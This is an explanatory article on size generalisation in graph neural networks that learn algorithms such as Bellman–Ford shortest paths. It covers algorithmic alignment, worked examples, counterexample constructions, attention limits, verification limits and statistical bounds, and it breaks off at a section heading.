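# Do neural networks trained on small graphs provably generalise to larger graphs when they learn the steps of an algorithm?

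## Graphs, message passing and what a size guarantee says

A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges. In a weighted graph, every edge has a number, called its weight, which can represent a length, a travel time or a price. The weights here are never negative. A standard problem is to find the length of the shortest route from one node, the source, to every other node. Exact algorithms for this problem have existed since the 1950s.

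A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train such networks to imitate classical algorithms, though not in order to replace them. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) treats shortest paths and similar problems as a controlled setting, where the right answer is available for every input and anyone can therefore check what a network has learned. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a practical motive: a network that reliably carries out the steps of an algorithm could be a component in a larger model for a harder task.

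Training graphs are often small, while the graphs a network is later used on can be far larger. Size generalisation is accuracy on graphs larger than any in the training set. An experiment can measure it only on the graphs tested, but a proof could establish it for a whole class of graphs, provided its assumptions hold. Such proofs are most advanced for the shortest-path problem.

### The Bellman–Ford step

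The Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps one number at each node, its current estimate of the distance from the source. At the start the source has the value 0 and every other node has a large placeholder value β, which means "not yet reached". The algorithm then repeats a single operation, the Bellman–Ford step, at all nodes simultaneously. Write d(v, t) for the value at node v after t steps and w(u, v) for the weight of the edge between u and v. The step is

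d(v, t) = min { d(u, t−1) + w(u, v) : u is a neighbour of v, or v itself }, with w(v, v) = 0.

Each node adds the weight of each connecting edge to that neighbour's distance estimate. Its new estimate is the smallest of these sums and its own old estimate, so the estimate can fall but never rise.

A three-node graph shows how the step works. Let s be the source, and let the edges s–a, a–b and s–b have weights 2, 3 and 7 respectively. Let β = 100.

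| | s | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After one step | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| After two steps | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| After three steps | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In the first step, b takes the smallest of its own value, 100, the 0 + 7 from s, and the 100 + 3 from a, which is 7. By the second step, a has the value 2, so the path through a has length 2 + 3 and b drops to 5. The values don't change after that.

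The 7 is the correct length of the shortest route from s to b that uses at most one edge, and 5 is the length of the shortest route that uses at most two. K steps compute each node's K-step distance, which is the length of the shortest route from the source with at most K edges, or β if there is no such route. On a graph with n nodes, n − 1 steps are always enough to find the true shortest distances, because a shortest route never needs to visit a node twice.

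If the placeholder β were 4 in the example, node b would start at 4, find no smaller value in either step, and stay at 4 although its real distance is 5. To exclude this, Nerem and colleagues require β to be greater than the sum of all edge weights in the graph, which is 12 here, so that every route without repeated nodes is shorter than β. For any fixed β, their theorem therefore doesn't cover graphs whose total weight is β or more. They also leave nodes that the source cannot reach out of the training loss, because they consider the value at such nodes arbitrary. Wittig and colleagues define the step for any non-negative starting values, so β is one of many possible inputs to their target function.

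The starting values also mark the source. In a ring of identical nodes with identical edge weights and no such mark, every node receives the same information in every round, so every node ends with the same value, whatever the network computes. Wittig and colleagues prove more generally that, without a mark on the source, no standard network of the kind described next can approximate shortest-path distances to arbitrary accuracy.

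### A layer that can copy the step

The networks in question are message-passing networks, in which each node repeatedly updates its value from its neighbours' values and the edge weights. One round of updating is a layer. With h(v, ℓ) for the value at node v after layer ℓ, a layer has the form

h(v, ℓ) = Update( h(v, ℓ−1), Aggregate { Message( h(u, ℓ−1), w(u, v) ) } ),

where u runs over the neighbours of v and, in the shortest-path work, over v itself. Message and Update are small ordinary neural networks, and training adjusts the numbers inside them, the network's weights. (These have nothing to do with the edge weights, which belong to the input.) Aggregation is the rule that merges the incoming messages into one: their minimum, maximum, mean or sum, or attention, which is an average whose proportions the network computes for itself. The value at a node can be a single number or a list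 of numbers.

A message-passing layer is a Bellman–Ford step if the message is the neighbour's value plus the edge weight, the aggregation is the minimum, and the update passes the result on unchanged.

Nerem and colleagues work this out for about the smallest layer that can do it, one with five adjustable numbers. In a slightly simplified notation, its message is ReLU(p·h + q·w + c₁), where h is the neighbour's value, w is the edge weight, and ReLU is the function that replaces a negative number by zero and leaves any other number alone. Its update is ReLU(g·z + c₂), where z is the smallest message. Setting p = q = g = 1 and c₁ = c₂ = 0 gives the Bellman–Ford step exactly. Other settings do so too, since all that matters is the combined effect of the two networks:

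g·p = 1, g·q = 1, g·c₁ + c₂ = 0, with g positive and c₁ not negative.

With p = q = 4, g = ¼ and both constants zero, node b receives three messages in the second step: 4·0 + 4·7 = 28 from s, 4·2 + 4·3 = 20 from a, and 4·7 = 28 from itself. The smallest is 20, and a quarter of it is 5, the correct value. The sign conditions matter because with p = q = g = −1, the products g·p and g·q still equal 1, but every message is zero or negative before the ReLU and zero after it, so the layer outputs 0 at every node.

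Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so a proof about a trained network has to determine products such as g·p and g·q rather than the individual weights. Larger networks have even more freedom, but they can still implement the same solution. The first matrix of the message network adds the neighbour's value to the edge weight, and the later matrices carry the sum along one coordinate, with all other entries set to zero. Nerem and colleagues use a construction like this to show that a minimum-aggregation network with L layers can exactly carry out K Bellman–Ford steps if L is at least K.

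### Algorithmic alignment

The match between layer and step is the standard example of algorithmic alignment, which means designing a network so that its parts match the steps of a known algorithm. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* and defined it by two requirements. First, replacing each of the network's modules with the right simple function must turn the whole network into the algorithm. Second, each module must be able to learn its function from few examples. They measure alignment by multiplying the number of modules by the number of examples needed to learn the hardest function, and a smaller product means better alignment.

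A single unstructured neural network could also represent Bellman–Ford on graphs up to a given size, but it would have to learn the entire loop, over all rounds, nodes and neighbours, from examples. A message-passing network has the loop built into its architecture, so training only has to find the short calculation inside it. Xu and colleagues extend this point from shortest paths to dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining answers to smaller problems of the same type.

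The aggregation determines how much the network still has to learn. Robinson (2023), in a Stanford lecture on this material, observes that with minimum aggregation the inner network only has to learn addition, which is linear. With sum aggregation, the network must build the minimum itself. For example, it can exponentiate the negated messages, add them up, take the logarithm and negate the result, which gives a soft approximation of the minimum. Both networks therefore align with Bellman–Ford to some degree, but the one with minimum aggregation has much less to learn.

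Alignment is a reason to expect good results from limited data. Xu and colleagues support this with a theorem on sample size, but it covers new inputs from the same distribution as the training data and does not by itself guarantee anything about larger graphs. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay in The Gradient about early experiments in the field, warns that not every expressive graph neural network will do well on an algorithmic task, especially on inputs unlike the training data. *MINAR* (2026) describes the benefit of alignment as a hypothesis of the earlier work, and credits Nerem and colleagues with later proving that a properly designed network will learn one specific algorithm.

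### Three ways to be larger

A message-passing network can run on a graph of any size. The five-number layer above uses the same five numbers at every node and along every edge, so it needs no new parameters when the graph grows from three nodes to three million, and it can take the minimum of any number of messages. This doesn't guarantee that the output is right. A layer with g·q = 1.5 also runs on three million nodes, but its output is wrong at most of them.

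"Larger" also covers several different changes, and a network can cope with one and fail on another.

A graph can gain nodes without requiring the network to handle much that is new, if each node's surroundings stay the same. For example, a square grid with edges of weight 1 and the source near the middle could have a hundred nodes or a million. In a two-layer network, the output at a node depends only on what lies within two edges of it. Near the source, the two grids are identical within that range, so any two-layer network gives the same outputs there on both.

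A node can have more neighbours than any node had in training. Minimum aggregation handles this well, because extra messages change the result only if one of them is the smallest. The soft minimum built from a sum also changes with the number of messages. If n neighbours all send the message x, it returns x − log n, which is about x − 1.4 for four neighbours and x − 6.9 for a thousand. A network could learn to correct for four neighbours and still be very inaccurate with a thousand. The number of neighbours also matters for proofs. Wittig and colleagues show that their general method of proof does not apply to networks with plain sum aggregation when the number of neighbours has no upper limit.

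Finally, the routes can be longer. They can have more edges, in which case the algorithm needs more steps, or they can have the same number of edges but larger weights, which puts the distances outside the range of the training data. For example, a network that computes the correct distance but cuts off anything above 10 has zero error on every training graph whose distances stay below 10, yet it outputs 10 for a node at distance 50. The graph containing that node may have only two nodes, but it still counts as larger than the training graphs here because its route is longer.

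A guarantee for "graphs of any size" may therefore be weaker than it sounds. The theorem of Nerem and colleagues allows any number of nodes and neighbours, but it limits the total edge weight for a given β and covers only routes of at most K edges. The error it permits also grows in proportion to the distance, which matters for some uses. An error of one per cent is 0.05 at distance 5 and 50 at distance 5,000.

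### Two kinds of guarantee

Two quantities describe how well training has gone. The training error is the average error on the labelled training nodes. If there are N of them and the target is the K-step distance, then

training error = (1/N) × the sum, over the training nodes v, of | network's output at v − d(v, K) |.

Because this is an average, it can hide a large error at a single node. A training error of 0.01 over 100 nodes is compatible with an error of 1 at one node and none elsewhere, and for this reason N turns up in several of the bounds. The penalised loss adds a charge for the network's weights:

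penalised loss = training error + η × penalty.

The penalty might count the nonzero weights or add up their absolute values, and the number η sets how much it matters relative to accuracy. The penalty helps choose between networks that fit the training data perfectly, which is useful because networks that agree on all the small graphs may disagree on the large ones.

A low value of either quantity can support a guarantee of one of two strengths. An average-case guarantee bounds the error on average, or with high probability, for graphs drawn from a stated source. Xu and colleagues define successful learning this way: on a fresh input from the source of the training data, the error must be below a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A model can meet this definition and still fail completely on a rare set of inputs. The guarantee also covers only graphs that the source can produce,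 so if the source never produces a graph with more than 20 nodes, the guarantee does not apply to a graph with 21. Nerem and colleagues point out that in size generalisation the training and test graphs may have no overlap, and that the usual statistical theory then applies only under restrictive assumptions about how the graphs arise. An average-case guarantee can still concern size, but only if its source produces graphs of different sizes by a common rule.

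A worst-case guarantee is an error bound that holds for every input in a stated class, with no probability attached. A single graph in the class that exceeds the bound refutes the guarantee, even if that graph would never occur in practice. Textbooks prove this kind of correctness for Bellman–Ford itself. Wittig and colleagues judge that most earlier analyses of learned algorithms give average-case guarantees and limited insight into the worst case, and they name the work of Nerem and colleagues as a notable exception.

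In these terms, the question of whether small graphs suffice becomes precise: which training set, penalty and loss level imply what error on which class of graphs? A worst-case answer says that if the penalised loss on a given training set is within ε of the lowest value that any setting of the weights can reach, then the error is at most a stated amount at every node of every graph in a given class. Changing one of these five parts can affect the others. For example, a different penalty may call for a different training set, or a wider class of graphs may come with a weaker bound on the error.

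The guarantee also applies only if the network has already reached a low loss, however it got there. Wittig and colleagues state that their results do not guarantee that gradient descent, the usual training method, will achieve this.

### K steps on any graph

These theorems usually cover K Bellman–Ford steps for a fixed K, and computing K steps on any graph is a weaker guarantee than finding shortest paths on any graph. Suppose K is 2 and the graph is a chain of 1,000 nodes with edges of weight 1 and the source at one end. The correct two-step output is 0, 1 and 2 at the first three nodes and the placeholder β at the other 997. A network that produces this output has zero error by the theorem's standard, on a graph that may be hundreds of times larger than any in its training set, but it has found the distance to only three nodes. Unfinished results can also be plausible distances instead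 of placeholders. After one step, node b in the three-node example holds 7, although the shortest route has length 5.

The two claims coincide only on graphs where the shortest route from the source to each node has at most K edges. Some very large graphs meet this condition, such as a star with the source at its centre. On a chain, the number of steps needed grows with the number of nodes, while K keeps the value it had in training.

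The main result is now worded more carefully on this point. In their 2025 abstract, Nerem and colleagues wrote that the trained networks "exactly implement the Bellman-Ford (BF) algorithm" and are guaranteed to extrapolate to arbitrary shortest-path problems, including instances of any size, although the theorem in that version was already about K steps. In the abstract of the version published at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim that the network implements K steps of the algorithm and computes K-step distances up to an error proportional to ε. Routes of more than K steps require running the trained network again on its own output, which carries the errors of one pass into the next.

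## Why fitting every small graph does not settle larger ones

A network can be exactly right on every training graph, and even on every graph up to a certain size, and still be wrong by any amount on a larger one. Adding a single term to a correct network can cause this failure if the term stays at zero until some quantity exceeds its highest value in training.

### Two networks with zero training error

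Take a network with sum aggregation that solves some task exactly on all graphs, and suppose that no node in the training graphs has more than D neighbours. Give every message one extra number that always equals 1. The sum of these ones at a node is its degree, the number of its neighbours. Then let the last update add

c · ReLU(degree − D)

to the output. The degree never exceeds D in training, so the new term is zero there and the training error stays at zero. With D = 4 and c = 10, the output is off by 10 at a node with five neighbours and by 9,960 at a node with a thousand. The training set could even contain every graph with at most D + 1 nodes, because no node in such a graph can have more than D neighbours.

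Minimum aggregation rules out this construction, since the minimum of any number of ones is 1 and the network cannot count its messages. But it allows a different one. Take a network that computes K Bellman–Ford steps exactly, and let its last update turn each distance x into

x + c · ReLU(x − M),

where M is larger than every distance in the training set. The training error is again zero, and at a distance x above M the error is |c|·(x − M), which has no upper limit. The network described earlier that cuts off every distance above 10 is the case M = 10 and c = −1.

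Some training sets also label nodes that the source cannot reach in K steps, where the correct output is the placeholder β. The extra term then has to vanish at β too, and three ReLUs are enough for that. If the largest training distance is 10 and β is 1,000, the term

c · [ ReLU(x − 10) − 2·ReLU(x − 110) + ReLU(x − 210) ]

is zero up to 10, climbs to 100c at a distance of 110, and is zero again from 210 onwards.

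More training data of the same kind only raises the threshold beyond which a network can fail undetected. A training node at distance 20 reveals the error in a network with M = 10, but every finite training set has a largest distance and a largest degree, and the same construction gives a network that fits the whole set and fails beyond those values.

Limiting the weights helps in part, because it caps c and therefore how fast the error can grow. The tightest limit that still allows the correct network lets the output change by at most 1 for each unit of change in the distance. This limit rules out every positive c, but it still allows the cut-off network, whose output rises with slope 1 up to M and is flat afterwards. Only a training example beyond M can rule that network out. Proofs that rely on such limits therefore also need a bounded range of inputs, which the training examples can then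 cover.

A penalty that adds η to the loss for each nonzero weight or threshold can rule out the second network without any training example beyond M. The extra term in that network needs three more nonzero numbers: a weight into the new unit, the unit's threshold and a weight out of it. The term leaves the training error unchanged, so it raises the penalised loss by 3η. A network whose penalised loss is close enough to the lowest possible therefore cannot contain this extra term.

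A penalty on absolute values is less strict. A network can split the factor c between the incoming and outgoing weights, and the split with the smallest penalty adds 2·√(|c|·(1 + M)). With M = 10, that is 6.6 for c = 1 but only 0.066 for c = 0.0001. A network within some tolerance of the lowest loss can therefore keep a small c, which produces an error that grows slowly with distance. An error bound proportional to the distance allows such an error.

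### Counting edges

A penalty helps only if the correct network is the cheapest one that fits the data, and this isn't always so. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, give an example with three adjustable numbers. The task is to count the edges of a graph. Every node starts with the value 1, and a single linear layer multiplies the node's own value by w₁, multiplies the sum of its neighbours' values by w₂, and adds a constant b. The network then adds up the results over all nodes. On a graph with n nodes and e edges, its output is

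n·(w₁ + b) + 2e·w₂,

because each edge contributes once from each end. The output is right on all graphs only if w₁ + b = 0 and w₂ = ½.

Suppose all the training graphs are rings, which have as many edges as nodes. Then setting w₁ = 1 and the other two numbers to zero also fits them perfectly. This network counts nodes, so it is right on a ring of any size, but on ten nodes that are all connected to each other it outputs 10 instead of 45. Whenever the ratio of nodes to edges is the same in all training graphs, infinitely many solutions fit them perfectly, and gradient descent with a small learning rate converges to the one nearest its random starting point. Yehudai and colleagues show that this solution is wrong with probability 1.

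The usual penalties don't reliably select the correct solution. On rings, the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squares is w₁ = b = ⅙ and w₂ = ⅓, which outputs 33⅓ for the ten connected nodes. Minimising the sum of absolute values selects the correct solution on rings, but not on graphs with fewer than half as many edges as nodes.

Training on a single edge and a triangle solves the problem. The single edge has two nodes and one edge, while the triangle has three of each. Because their ratios of nodes to edges differ, fitting both graphs forces w₁ + b = 0 and w₂ = ½. Fitting rings of every size up to a million does not force these values, because every ring has the same ratio.

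### Local patterns

For networks with more layers, Yehudai and colleagues use d-patterns to describe how a node's surroundings affect its output. A node's 0-pattern is its starting label, taken from a finite set. Its d-pattern is its (d−1)-pattern together with the number of neighbours that have each (d−1)-pattern. If all nodes start with the same label, a node's 1-pattern is its degree, and its 2-pattern is its degree together with its neighbours' degrees.

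A chain of four nodes has two different 2-patterns. An end node has one neighbour, of degree 2, and an inner node has two neighbours, of degrees 1 and 2. A chain of five adds a third, since its middle node has two neighbours of degree 2. Longer chains add no new 2-patterns.

A network with d layers provably gives the same output at any two nodes with the same d-pattern. Conversely, for any finite set of d-patterns and any choice of output for each, some network with d + 2 layers provably produces exactly those outputs. The construction uses sum aggregation to count the neighbours of each type, turns the counts into yes-or-no indicators, and stores the chosen outputs as if in a lookup table.

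The main theorem follows from this freedom. Suppose that a d-layer network solves a task whose output is one number per graph, and that every large test graph contains at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in the small training graphs. Then there is another network, with at most three more layers, that solves the task perfectly on the small graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on every large one. This network computes an extra number for each node, 1 if the node's pattern is unseen and 0 otherwise, sums these over the graph, and multiplies the total by a large factor. The term c·ReLU(degree − D) does the same for one type of unseen pattern.

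For tasks with an output at each node, the theorem concerns the proportion of nodes a network gets wrong. If a group of patterns covers 0.1 per cent of the nodes in small graphs and 60 per cent in large ones, some network gets only 0.1 per cent of nodes wrong in small graphs but 60 per cent wrong in large ones.

Whether patterns change with size depends on where the graphs come from. If every pair of nodes in a graph of n nodes has an edge with a fixed probability p, the average degree is about n·p, so doubling the number of nodes roughly doubles the average degree. When n is large, the smaller and larger graphs almost certainly have no patterns in common. In models of social networks where new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many edges, the highest degree also grows with the graph. A road network, however, can grow without much change in its local structure.

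The theorem assumes a finite set of node labels and edges without weights. Shortest-path problems often have real-valued edge weights, and then almost every new graph contains new patterns, even if it is the same size as the training graphs. In that setting, unfamiliar patterns cannot by themselves determine whether a network succeeds. The theorem does show that zero training error is not enough to guarantee generalisation to larger graphs. A guarantee for networks with a low penalised loss can still hold, because the network that stores a table of outputs may incur a very large penalty.

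### Did training find the bad solutions?

Even if a network exists that fits every small graph but fails on larger ones, training may not find it. In 2021, Yehudai and colleagues tested this by labelling random graphs with a randomly weighted "teacher" network and training a wider "student" network to reproduce the labels. This guaranteed that some choice of the student's weights would be correct at every size. They trained the student on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, where each pair of nodes was joined with probability 0.3, and penalised the squares of its weights.

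The students' error on new small graphs was almost zero. With the same edge probability, the error rose with graph size up to 150 nodes, and it kept rising up to 500 nodes in a further test. The students did far better when the probability was lowered as the graphs grew, so that the average degree stayed the same. In another test, where all graphs had 100 nodes and only the probability varied, the error was lowest at 0.15. The average degree there is about 15, the same as in a 50-node training graph. Adding larger graphs to the training set also helped. Networks with more layers generalised less well.

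The results on real data fit the theory less neatly, and evidently a change in local patterns is not the only thing that matters. The team used seven collections of molecules, proteins and social networks, training on the smaller half of the graphs in each and testing on the largest tenth. In five of the seven, accuracy was between 7 and 16 percentage points lower on the large graphs. The team also measured how much the local patterns differed between small and large graphs, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (nothing in common). The three social-network collections scored about 1, and all lost accuracy. But two collections of molecules that scored only 0.16 lost nearly 10 points each, while a protein collection that scored 0.48 lost nothing.

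One remedy was to first train the network to describe the patterns around each node, using both small graphs and unlabelled large ones. Average accuracy on the large graphs rose from 63.5 to 67.5 per cent, compared with 70 per cent on small graphs. This requires large graphs during training, so it doesn't show that training on small graphs alone is enough.

### When no weights would do

In all these examples, a correct network exists, but the training data fails to single it out. For some tasks, no network of the standard kind is correct. The earlier example of a ring without a marked source is one such case, and Wittig and colleagues give a more general argument that also applies to minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all the nodes of a graph using edges with the smallest possible total weight, and the task is to output that weight.

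Their argument uses two graphs with the same six nodes, here called a to f.

| | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| Edges of weight 1 | a–c, b–c, d–e, d–f | a–c, c–e, b–d, d–f |
| Edges of weight 3 | a–b, e–f | a–b, e–f |
| Edge of weight 5 | c–d | c–d |
| Cost of the minimum spanning tree | 9 | 7 |

The first graph is two triangles joined by the heavy edge c–d, so every spanning tree must include that edge. The second is a ring of six nodes with c–d running across it, so a spanning tree can leave that edge out.

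Colour refinement, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, shows why a message-passing network gives both graphs the same output. It starts by giving all nodes the same colour. In each round, two nodes of the same colour get different colours if their edges differ in weight or in the colours of the nodes at the other end. After one round on the first graph, a, b, e and f are grey, because each has one edge of weight 1 and one of weight 3. Nodes c and d, with edges of weight 1, 1 and 5, are black. The next round changes nothing, because every grey node has an edge of weight 1 to a black node and one of weight 3 to a grey node, and every black node has two edges of weight 1 to grey nodes and one of weight 5 to a black node. The second graph ends up with the same colours and the same connections between them.

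Nodes of the same colour receive the same inputs in every layer, so they end with the same value, whatever the network's weights. This holds for any number of layers and for all the aggregations considered here. Any output for the whole graph is therefore the same for both graphs, and it is off by at least 1 on one of them.

The first graph is enough to show that an unmarked network cannot compute shortest paths. With a as the source, the distances to a, b, e and f are 0, 2, 7 and 7, but the network gives all four nodes the same output. The output with the smallest maximum error is 3.5, which is off by 3.5 at a, e and f.

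Marking the source fixes this by giving node a its own colour, which separates b from e and f in the next rounds. Nodes e and f still share a colour, but they are the same distance from the source. Wittig and colleagues prove that any two nodes with the same colour after refinement with a marked source are equally far from it. In their experiments, only the networks given a marked source generalised.

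Marking a single node isn't enough to determine the cost of a minimum spanning tree. Wittig and colleagues construct two 14-node graphs, with costs of 39 and 31, that colour refinement cannot distinguish when one suitable node in each is marked. A stronger variant marks every node in turn, runs colour refinement each time, and compares the collected results. This determines how many pieces a graph falls into when only the edges up to a given weight are kept, and the cost of the tree follows from those numbers. For example, in one six-node graph, the edges of weight 1 reduce the six nodes to two pieces, the edges of weight 3 connect nothing further, and the edge of weight 5 joins the last two pieces, so the cost is 4·1 + 0·3 + 1·5 = 9. In another, an edge of weight 3 joins the last two pieces, so the cost is 4·1 + 1·3 = 7.

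These repairs show that suitable networks exist for graphs with a fixed number of nodes and edge weights in a bounded range, but each size may need a different network. For K Bellman–Ford steps from a marked source, the exact construction with minimum aggregation works at every size. The general repair theorem doesn't guarantee this for other tasks.

### Random starting values

Another way to break the symmetry is to give every node a random starting value. If the values are real numbers, two nodes almost never share one, and earlier research had proved that message-passing neural networks (MPNNs) with such values can approximate any property of graphs with a fixed number of nodes. In *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026) ask whether a single network can approximate a property on graphs of all sizes. Because the output varies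 from run to run, they study its average over all random starting values.

They assume that the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, is the same for all graph sizes. The change in the input is measured as the largest change at any single node. Networks with fixed weights and minimum, maximum or mean aggregation meet this assumption if they also average over the nodes at the end. Networks with plain sum aggregation meet it only when the number of neighbours is bounded.

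Under this assumption, infinitely many starting values are hardly better than a finite number. If the starting values lie between 0 and 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 10, rounding each value to the nearest of 500 evenly spaced levels changes the output by at most 0.01, on a graph of any size. The levels work like colours, and in a graph of a million nodes, about 2,000 nodes share each one, so the random values no longer identify individual nodes.

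Nerem, Black and colleagues build pairs of large graphs out of many small blocks, each of which is either a ring of six nodes or two separate triangles. Colour refinement cannot distinguish these blocks when each has only one colour. The blocks are paired and connected so that one pair in which both blocks are single-coloured is enough to hide which of the two large graphs it belongs to. If each node is randomly given one of two colours, a pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being coloured this way. In a graph with 10,240 pairs, only about one run in 22,000 has no such pair. For a fixed number of colours, the number of runs needed to distinguish the graphs grows exponentially with their size. So no single network of this type, whatever its weights, can approximate every property of graphs across all sizes, even if every node has a bounded number of neighbours.

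Some useful tasks remain possible on graphs of every size. One is detecting whether a given small tree occurs at a node. Four colours and 32 runs are enough to find a four-node tree with a probability of at least 95 per cent and no false alarms, whatever the size of the graph. Another is a local version of the spanning-tree task, in which the network finds edges that must be in every minimum spanning tree because each is lighter than every other edge between some small group of nodes and the rest of the graph. The network may misclassify a small fraction of the edges, but the number of colours, layers and runs doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

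The researchers also trained networks on graphs of 16 or 32 nodes to find bridges, which are edges whose removal disconnects part of the graph, and tested them on graphs of 512 nodes. Networks with identical starting values did no better than chance, and accuracy rose with the number of colours. Bridges that cut off larger groups were harder to find. In a separate test, a network learned on 20-node graphs to recognise nodes in triangles. Rounding the random values to two levels per coordinate after training lowered its score on 100-node graphs only slightly, from 93.98 to 93.35 out of 100.

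### Attention over many neighbours

The aggregation can also make a task impossible at large sizes. An attention layer gives each incoming message a score and converts the scores into proportions with the softmax function. Among n messages with scores s₁ to sₙ, message i gets the weight

exp(sᵢ/θ) / [ exp(s₁/θ) + … + exp(sₙ/θ) ],

where the number θ, the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. The output is the average of the messages with these weights. To imitate a minimum, attention has to put almost all the weight on the smallest message.

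In Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, a short lemma shows that this must fail when there are enough messages. If all scores lie between a lowest and a highest value, no weight can exceed

(1/n) · exp( (highest − lowest)/θ ).

If scores lie between −5 and 5 and the temperature is 1, the exponential of one score can be at most about 22,026 times that of another, so no message among a million can have a weight above about 0.022.

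Suppose that in a Bellman–Ford step the smallest message is 5 and all the others are 100, and the network gives the smallest the highest possible score and the others the lowest. With ten neighbours the output is 5.04, which is nearly right. With a million neighbours it is about 98, although the correct answer is still 5. The error grows with the number of neighbours, so a huge grid in which every node has four neighbours causes no difficulty.

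The lemma requires a limit on the scores that doesn't depend on n. Veličković and colleagues prove that Transformers, the networks behind large language models, have such a limit whenever their inputs come from a finite vocabulary. Each layer is continuous and so keeps bounded values bounded, and attention only forms averages. They also measured an average gap of 5.69 between the highest and lowest scores when the language model Gemma 2B processed about 4,000 tokens of code. With that gap, no item could receive more than half the weight once there were about 600 items.

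They also trained a small network with one attention layer to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent at 16 items, 89.7 per cent at 128, 53.8 per cent at 1,024 and 12.4 per cent at 16,384. Lowering the temperature when the attention weights were too evenly spread raised accuracy at 16,384 items only to 14.0 per cent, and they stress that the theorem still applies with this adjustment.

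Minimum aggregation avoids this problem. Attention with a temperature of zero also avoids it, because all the attention goes to the item with the highest score. But such attention is hard to train, and switching to it after training makes the result worse wherever the wrong item has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues prove that a wide gap between scores requires large network weights when the inputs are bounded, so a penalty that keeps those weights small also makes attention less sharp.

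### Checking a finished network

One could also ignore training and have a program check whether the finished network is accurate on all graphs. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange proved that this kind of check is undecidable in general for networks that give one output for a whole graph. Their result applies when the graphs can be arbitrarily large, with sufficiently rich node labels and no limit on the number of neighbours. No algorithm can take any such network and any requirement and always answer correctly whether some graph leads to an output that meets the requirement. A search through larger and larger graphs may find a violation if there is one, but if there is none, the search never ends.

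The problem is decidable for networks with an output at each node if the number of neighbours per node has a known limit, even if the graph can have any number of nodes. With two layers and at most four neighbours per node, an output depends on at most 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 nodes, which can be connected in finitely many ways. For each of these, a network built from ReLUs is a piecewise linear function of the node labels, so a program can check it for all possible labels. This can be impractical, because with three layers and ten neighbours an output depends on up to 1,111 nodes, and there are far too many ways to connect them to check each one.

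The impossibility result also holds for richer classes of graphs and requirements, and the positive result also holds for narrower ones. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* leaves the question open for the classes in between.

Undecidability means that no single procedure works for all networks, but a proof for a particular network can still be easy. For the five-number layer described earlier, the proof only requires checking the three equations and two sign conditions given there, which takes a few lines of arithmetic. If they hold, the layer carries out the Bellman–Ford step on every graph. Training rarely satisfies such equations exactly, so a useful theorem has to show that a low penalised loss makes them approximately true and then bound the remaining error.

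## Guarantees that hold on average over a family of graphs

Zero error on small graphs guarantees nothing about larger ones without an assumption that links the two. Statistical learning theory assumes that training and test graphs come from the same probability distribution, and its guarantees apply to the average error over that distribution.

### New graphs from the training source

*Theory of graph neural networks* (Jegelka, 2022) describes the standard setting, in which the training graphs are independent random draws from one source. A generalisation bound limits the gap between the average error on those graphs and the expected error on a new draw from the same source.

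For a single fixed network whose error on any graph lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound. With T training graphs, the gap is at most

√( log(2/δ) / (2T) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.014, and four times as many graphs would halve it. A trained network isn't fixed in advance, since training picks it to do well on these very graphs. Bounds for trained networks therefore need an extra term, which depends on how varied the possible networks or inputs are and also shrinks as T grows.

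More training graphs tighten the bound, but they don't extend it to graph sizes that the source of the training data never produces. Jegelka treats larger test graphs as a distribution shift, meaning that the test data come from a different source.

Even when a source produces graphs of every size, a low average error doesn't guarantee a low error on large graphs. The probabilities of all sizes add up to 1, so almost all the probability falls on graphs below some finite size, as Levin and Chandrasekaran (2026) point out in *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling*. Suppose a graph has n nodes with probability 1/2ⁿ. Graphs with more than 20 nodes then have a total probability of about one in a million. If a network had the maximum error of 1 on all of them, they would add only about a millionth to its average error.

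### Fewer examples through alignment

The sample-size theorem of Xu and colleagues is also a bound of this kind. Their measure of alignment is the number of modules multiplied by the number of examples needed to learn the hardest one, given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If this measure is 5,000, then 5,000 training examples are enough for the whole network. Its error on a new example is then at most a constant times ε, with probability at least 1 minus a constant times δ.

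The proof simplifies training considerably by assuming that the modules learn one after another, each with the correct intermediate results as labels. Training data for shortest paths usually provides only the final distances, or the distances after each step, and not the correct output of every module. Xu and colleagues leave the analysis of training on only the final answers to future work, although they saw the same pattern in experiments of that type. The proof also requires that small changes in the training inputs cause only small changes in the learned function, and that each learned module has a bounded Lipschitz constant.

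The constants in the theorem can be large. If every module can double an error in its input, a chain of ten can multiply an error in the first module's output by 2⁹ = 512. The constants also depend on the maximum number of objects in an example, which the theorem fixes in advance.

The benefit of alignment comes from the cost of learning each module. For a wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent, Xu and colleagues bound the number of examples needed to learn a polynomial. For the sum of two numbers, their formula is proportional to

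(√2 + log(1/δ)) / ε².

A function that loops over many objects has many more terms, and its bound is higher. One example is the sum of squared differences between all pairs of objects. With 30 objects, the bound for a single unstructured network is on the order of 30², or 900, times the bound for a graph neural network.

Better alignment therefore saves examples, but only for the distribution that the examples come from.

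### One source for small and large graphs

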